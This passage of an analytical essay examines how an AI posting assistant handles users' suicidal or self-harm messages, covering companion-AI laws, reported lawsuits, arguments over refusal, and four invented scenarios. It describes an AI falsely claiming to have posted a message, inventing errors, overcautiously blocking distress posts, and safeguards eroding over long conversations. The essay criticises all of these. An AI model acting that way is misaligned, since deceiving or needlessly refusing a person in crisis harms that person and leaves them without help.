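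New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for detecting users' suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring those users to crisis services. It covers systems that simulate a lasting human-like relationship, for instance by remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about feelings.

It is unclear whether either law covers a posting agent. As enacted, both exclude some tools designed for productivity or technical help, which could exempt an agent that only schedules posts. An agent that remembers the user, asks how they are and talks with them every evening looks more like a companion, even if its maker doesn't call it one.

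Even when the laws cover an agent, they don't specify whether it should publish a user's message. A company could show a helpline number and then either post the message or refuse. Both laws mainly concern exchanges between the chatbot and its user, but a post also affects other people.

### Allegations about farewell notes

Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025. Among other things, they alleged that ChatGPT had offered to draft a farewell note. Dataconomy reported that OpenAI denied the allegations. It also described other lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged minors to end their lives or responded inadequately to them.

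The same month, the journalist Laura Reiley wrote in The New York Times that her adult daughter had asked ChatGPT before her death to improve a note to her parents. Reiley was describing conversations the family found afterwards, and no court has examined her account.

Neither case involves an agent that published anything, but both suggest that a rule covering only publication would be too narrow, because a user could have the assistant write a farewell note and then send it some other way. An assistant should not draft or polish such a note. It can tell the user it won't help with the wording, then ask what has happened and who could be with them.

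### Whether to publish at all

Some people would say the assistant should publish the post because it is the user's own speech on their own account, and none of the large platforms bans a plain written statement of despair. A company that lets people announce a promotion through its assistant but not a breakdown treats distressed adults as less entitled to speak. Refusal is particularly hard on someone who relies on the assistant because a disability makes the app difficult to use. Friends also can't help if they don't know the user is struggling.

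This argument is strongest when the user has written the message, is present and wants it posted now. It is weaker when the assistant has written the words or chosen the time, since the post is then only partly the user's. It also leaves out the people who will read the post. A right to speak does not oblige a company to deliver every message, especially one that describes a method to several hundred people.

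The opposing view is that an assistant should never publish suicidal content. An assistant can't verify that the user is safe, and neither the user nor the company can recall a post that others have copied. Some readers may be vulnerable. A simple ban is also easier to test than case-by-case judgements, and harder for a user to talk the assistant out of over a long conversation. If the assistant misjudges a subtle case, someone could die, so its maker might reasonably prefer a rule that staff can check.

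A ban on suicidal content still requires someone to define it. A broad definition would block a bereaved parent's tribute or a story of recovery, while a narrow one would miss a user who writes only that they are tired. A ban also assumes that not posting is safe. If a friend would have seen the message and come over to help, blocking it did harm that nobody will record.

The two sides disagree most about whether it is worse to publish a message that harms someone or to hold back one that would have brought help. No study has counted how often a posting assistant makes either mistake. An absolute ban seems hard to justify when the platforms allow written expressions of despair. Always publishing is also a poor rule, because it would send out scheduled farewells and private writing when the user is not there to reconsider. An assistant could reasonably publish written distress when the user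 is present and wants to tell people now, but refuse to publish instructions for self-harm, encouragement of it, or scheduled farewells.

### Whether refusal is pointless

Most users can post without the assistant, so refusing often doesn't stop them. But some people will give up if posting takes an extra step, and whether that is good depends on what would have happened to the post.

Suppose an assistant refuses to publish 100 distressed posts and 80 of the users publish them anyway. Those 80 gain nothing from the refusal and may feel rejected. If the other 20 had posted and received replies at the rate O'Dea and colleagues found on Twitter, about 16 would have had a reply. Roughly ten of the first replies would have been potentially helpful and four dismissive or worse. At the much lower rate Kaminsky and colleagues found, only two or three of the 20 would have had any reply. Refusing could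 therefore prevent more kind replies than cruel ones.

Obstacles do help elsewhere in suicide prevention. Saltz and Leibowicz list restricting access to lethal means among evidence-based ways to protect people, even though a determined person may find another way. The comparison is limited, because a post is not a means of suicide and may be how the person gets help.

Refusal has the most effect when the user would not have posted the words themselves. For example, a diary entry that an agent publishes while its user is asleep would otherwise have stayed private. An assistant that won't write up a self-harm method for an audience at least avoids adding to the harm, whatever the user does next.

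### Why the assistant should not pretend to have posted

An assistant that falsely tells a user their message is up leaves them worse off than if it had openly refused, even if the lie avoids an argument, calms the user and keeps readers from seeing the post. The user believes their friends know and waits for replies that can't come. After an hour of silence, someone who already feels like a burden has what looks like proof that nobody cares.

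The lie also stops them from looking for help elsewhere, because a user who believes the message is up has no reason to ring a sister or post it themselves. If they then open the app and don't find the post, they will probably stop trusting the assistant, including when it gives them a helpline number, though no study has measured this loss of trust.

Smaller deceptions cause similar problems. An assistant might invent a connection error, soften the wording without saying so, or show the post only to a few people while implying that everyone can see it. In each case the user is misled about what their friends know.

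Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules both favor declining openly over deceiving the user. thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage in which Anthropic wants Claude to be a "transparent conscientious objector", who need not give reasons for declining but must make clear that it isn't helping. In an example about confidential instructions, OpenAI tells models to refuse rather than lie. It allows lying only as a last resort, to protect information marked confidential or when a user is clearly acting in bad faith, and neither exception applies to a person in distress.

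An assistant can hold back a message without lying about it. It can tell the user that it has saved the message, that nobody else has seen it, and that it would like to help them reach someone now. The best argument for pretending to have posted it is that this might gain a few hours on a dangerous night, but telling the truth can gain the same hours. Some users will leave and post the message themselves, but then at least their friends will see it.

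### A possible procedure

The procedure below is an inference from research on platforms, news coverage and crisis services. No trial has tested it, and parts of it may be wrong.

1. Decide from the draft and the conversation whether there is a current concern. If there isn't, publish the post like any other.
2. If there is, ask how the user is. Ask directly about suicide if anything points to it, and give a crisis contact in the same message.
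3. Ask whom the user wants to reach, and offer the quickest way to reach that person.
4. Suggest at most one or two changes, and show them beside the user's own words.
5. Tell the user exactly what has gone out, to whom, and what hasn't.

The four requests that follow are invented, and each makes a different step difficult.

### A message telling friends the user is struggling

Suppose that at nine in the evening, a user asks the assistant to post a message telling their 300 followers that the user has had an awful month and would like some company. The assistant has the text of the message, the time of the request and perhaps an earlier conversation about a break-up. It has no information about which followers are close friends or whether any of them are looking at their phones.

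The message asks for company and mentions neither self-harm nor dying, so the assistant should be ready to publish it. It is worth asking first whether the user hopes someone in particular will see it. If the user expressed thoughts of suicide earlier in the conversation, the assistant should also ask about those plainly. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a method used by crisis hotlines in which trained members of the public ask whether a person is thinking of hurting themselves, encourage them to accept help and refer them to it.

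If the user names a friend, the assistant can offer to message that friend as well as publish the post. Studies disagree widely about how often posts expressing distress get replies, so relying on the post alone is risky. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was exploring one-click messages to saved contacts with suggested wording, and an agent connected to a messaging app could offer something similar. The assistant should keep the message in the user's words.

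Holding the post until morning would make little sense because the user wants company now. Narrowing the audience could help if the followers include colleagues or strangers, but that is the user's choice. After publishing, the assistant might say, "Your post is up, and all your followers can see it. I've also texted Sam. I haven't contacted anyone else."

The assistant could also offer to watch for replies. Many of the young people Brown and colleagues interviewed had been harassed, so a user might want to see messages from friends first and leave the rest until later. The assistant should not delete or hide replies without asking, since even a clumsy message from an uncle may lead to a visit.

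### A recovery post with healed scars

Another user wants to share a beach photograph with a caption saying it has been a year since they last hurt themselves. Pale scars are visible on one arm. The assistant can see the picture and caption, and the conversation so far has been about which of two photographs is more flattering.

When a user celebrating a good year asks to post a photograph that shows healed scars, the assistant should publish it and can congratulate them as a friend would. It doesn't need to ask whether they are safe. A sudden question about suicide would imply that their body is a warning sign. Nearly everyone in the Swansea survey who had a post removed over healed scars found the removal harmful.

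The assistant should still mention what the platform may do with the post. Instagram puts a screen over pictures of healed scars and shows them only to adults, so a 17-year-old's classmates may never see the photograph. A user who knows this can send it to friends directly or post the caption with another picture, and won't assume that friends who don't reply aren't interested. The assistant can explain the rule without suggesting that the user cover the scars.

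One reason for more caution is that the professionals on the #chatsafe panels were more inclined than the young people to advise against sharing pictures of scars. Some viewers may also find the pictures upsetting. If the user asks for advice, the assistant can mention this and offer to add a content warning. But the evidence that such pictures harm viewers is weak, and the assistant shouldn't lecture a user who didn't ask.

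Details in the post could change the answer. If the caption explained how the user had injured themselves, the assistant should point out that sentence and suggest removing it. If the injuries were recent, it should decline to publish the photograph, ask whether the user needs medical care, and offer to help them put what happened into words. Image software may confuse old scars with new wounds, so the assistant should check the caption and the conversation before it raises the subject.

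### A farewell message scheduled for midnight

At half past nine, a user gives the assistant a message thanking everyone and saying goodbye, and asks it to publish the message at midnight. The message sounds final, but neither its wording nor the delay shows whether the user is leaving a social network, moving abroad or planning to die.

The assistant should ask at once, while the user is there to answer. It could ask, "Are you saying goodbye to this account, or are you thinking about ending your life?", which is hard to misunderstand. If the user is closing the account and the rest of the conversation is consistent with that, the assistant can schedule the post without asking anything more.

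If the user says yes, or avoids the question in a way that adds to the concern, the assistant should not schedule the message. Friends who read it at midnight may be too late to help, and many will be asleep. Meta's rule on suicide notes seems meant to give friends time to act, and a scheduled post could use up that time. The assistant should ask whether the user has already hurt themselves or is in danger now. If so, the user needs the emergency services before any discussion of the post.

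Otherwise, the assistant should try to get another person involved before midnight. It could say, "I'm not going to schedule this. I've saved it, and nobody else has seen it. Can I message your brother now and ask him to ring you?" It should also give the user a crisis line and keep talking while they decide. If the brother doesn't answer, it can suggest someone else.

Simply declining has a serious drawback here, because the message may be the only thing the user was willing to tell anyone. Publishing it immediately could bring help within minutes, but it could also bring abuse, and hundreds of people would read a farewell. A private message to one person who is awake keeps most of the benefit. If the user refuses to send anything except the farewell but agrees to send it to a friend now, with a line asking the friend to call, that seems better than nobody knowing. Someone who believes an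 assistant should never send suicidal content would disagree, and no research settles the point. The assistant should still leave out any description of a method, but keep anything that shows the friend how urgent the danger is.

The hold on a post should not depend on the model's memory. If safeguards can weaken over a long conversation, a model that declined to post at half past nine might agree to at eleven. The developer can have the publishing software block the post until the user completes a new check, so that the message isn't sent just because the model was persuaded or the post was left in a queue.

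If the user refuses all help or stops answering, the assistant must not publish the farewell by default or message relatives on its own initiative. If the user has named a trusted contact, the company can reach that person as arranged. Otherwise, trained staff have to decide whether to call for help, under a policy the company explained to the user beforehand. Calling for help may be the only option left for someone alone and in immediate danger, despite the risk of a mistaken or harmful visit from responders.

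### An agent that turns a private journal into daily posts

The last user is not present when the agent posts. In October they asked it to read their journal each morning and turn it into a short public post, and for weeks the posts have been cheerful ones about recipes and a new dog. One morning the user writes in the journal that they hurt themselves the night before and can't see the point of anything.

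This agent may know more about the user than the assistants in the other three examples, because it has weeks of entries that show their mood changing. But the user never chose to share this entry. They agreed to a routine when the journal was about the dog, and probably didn't imagine writing an entry like this one. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects, but deciding to announce someone's self-harm goes far beyond filling in a detail.

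The agent should hold the post. Holding it does less harm here than in the other cases, because the user wasn't trying to tell anyone, and no friend misses a message meant for them. By default, OpenAI wants models to treat material as confidential if nobody has said whether they may share it. The agent also shouldn't replace the entry with something cheerful. Followers who saw another picture of the dog would assume that all was well, and a friend who had begun to worry might decide not to call.

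The agent then needs to contact the user. A colleague could see a notification about self-harm on the user's locked phone, so the first message should say only that the agent has held today's post and needs to check something. Once the user opens the message, the agent can explain what it read, say that it hasn't posted anything, ask how they are and give a crisis contact. It can help them write to someone if they want friends to know, and it should keep the entry private if they prefer.

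If the user doesn't reply, the agent should pause the daily posts and message the user again later in the day. As with the midnight message, it may contact someone else only if the user arranged that in advance or the company's emergency policy allows it.

Much of this is easier to settle when the user sets up the routine. The agent can ask which subjects it should never post about automatically, what it should do after a worrying entry and whether it may contact anyone. OpenAI also requires a time limit on any task an agent carries out alone, and when the limit is reached the agent must stop until the user agrees to continue. A monthly renewal would remind the user that the agent is still reading the journal.

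It is probably better to ask the user to approve only the entries that raise concern than to ask about every post. OpenAI warns that people who face constant requests for confirmation get used to approving them automatically, and someone who has approved thirty posts about a dog may approve the thirty-first without reading it. If the check wrongly flagged 1% of harmless entries, a user who wrote every day would get about four unnecessary questions a year. At 5% it would be about 18, which many people would still accept if the agent asked tactfully and let the matter drop when they said they were fine.
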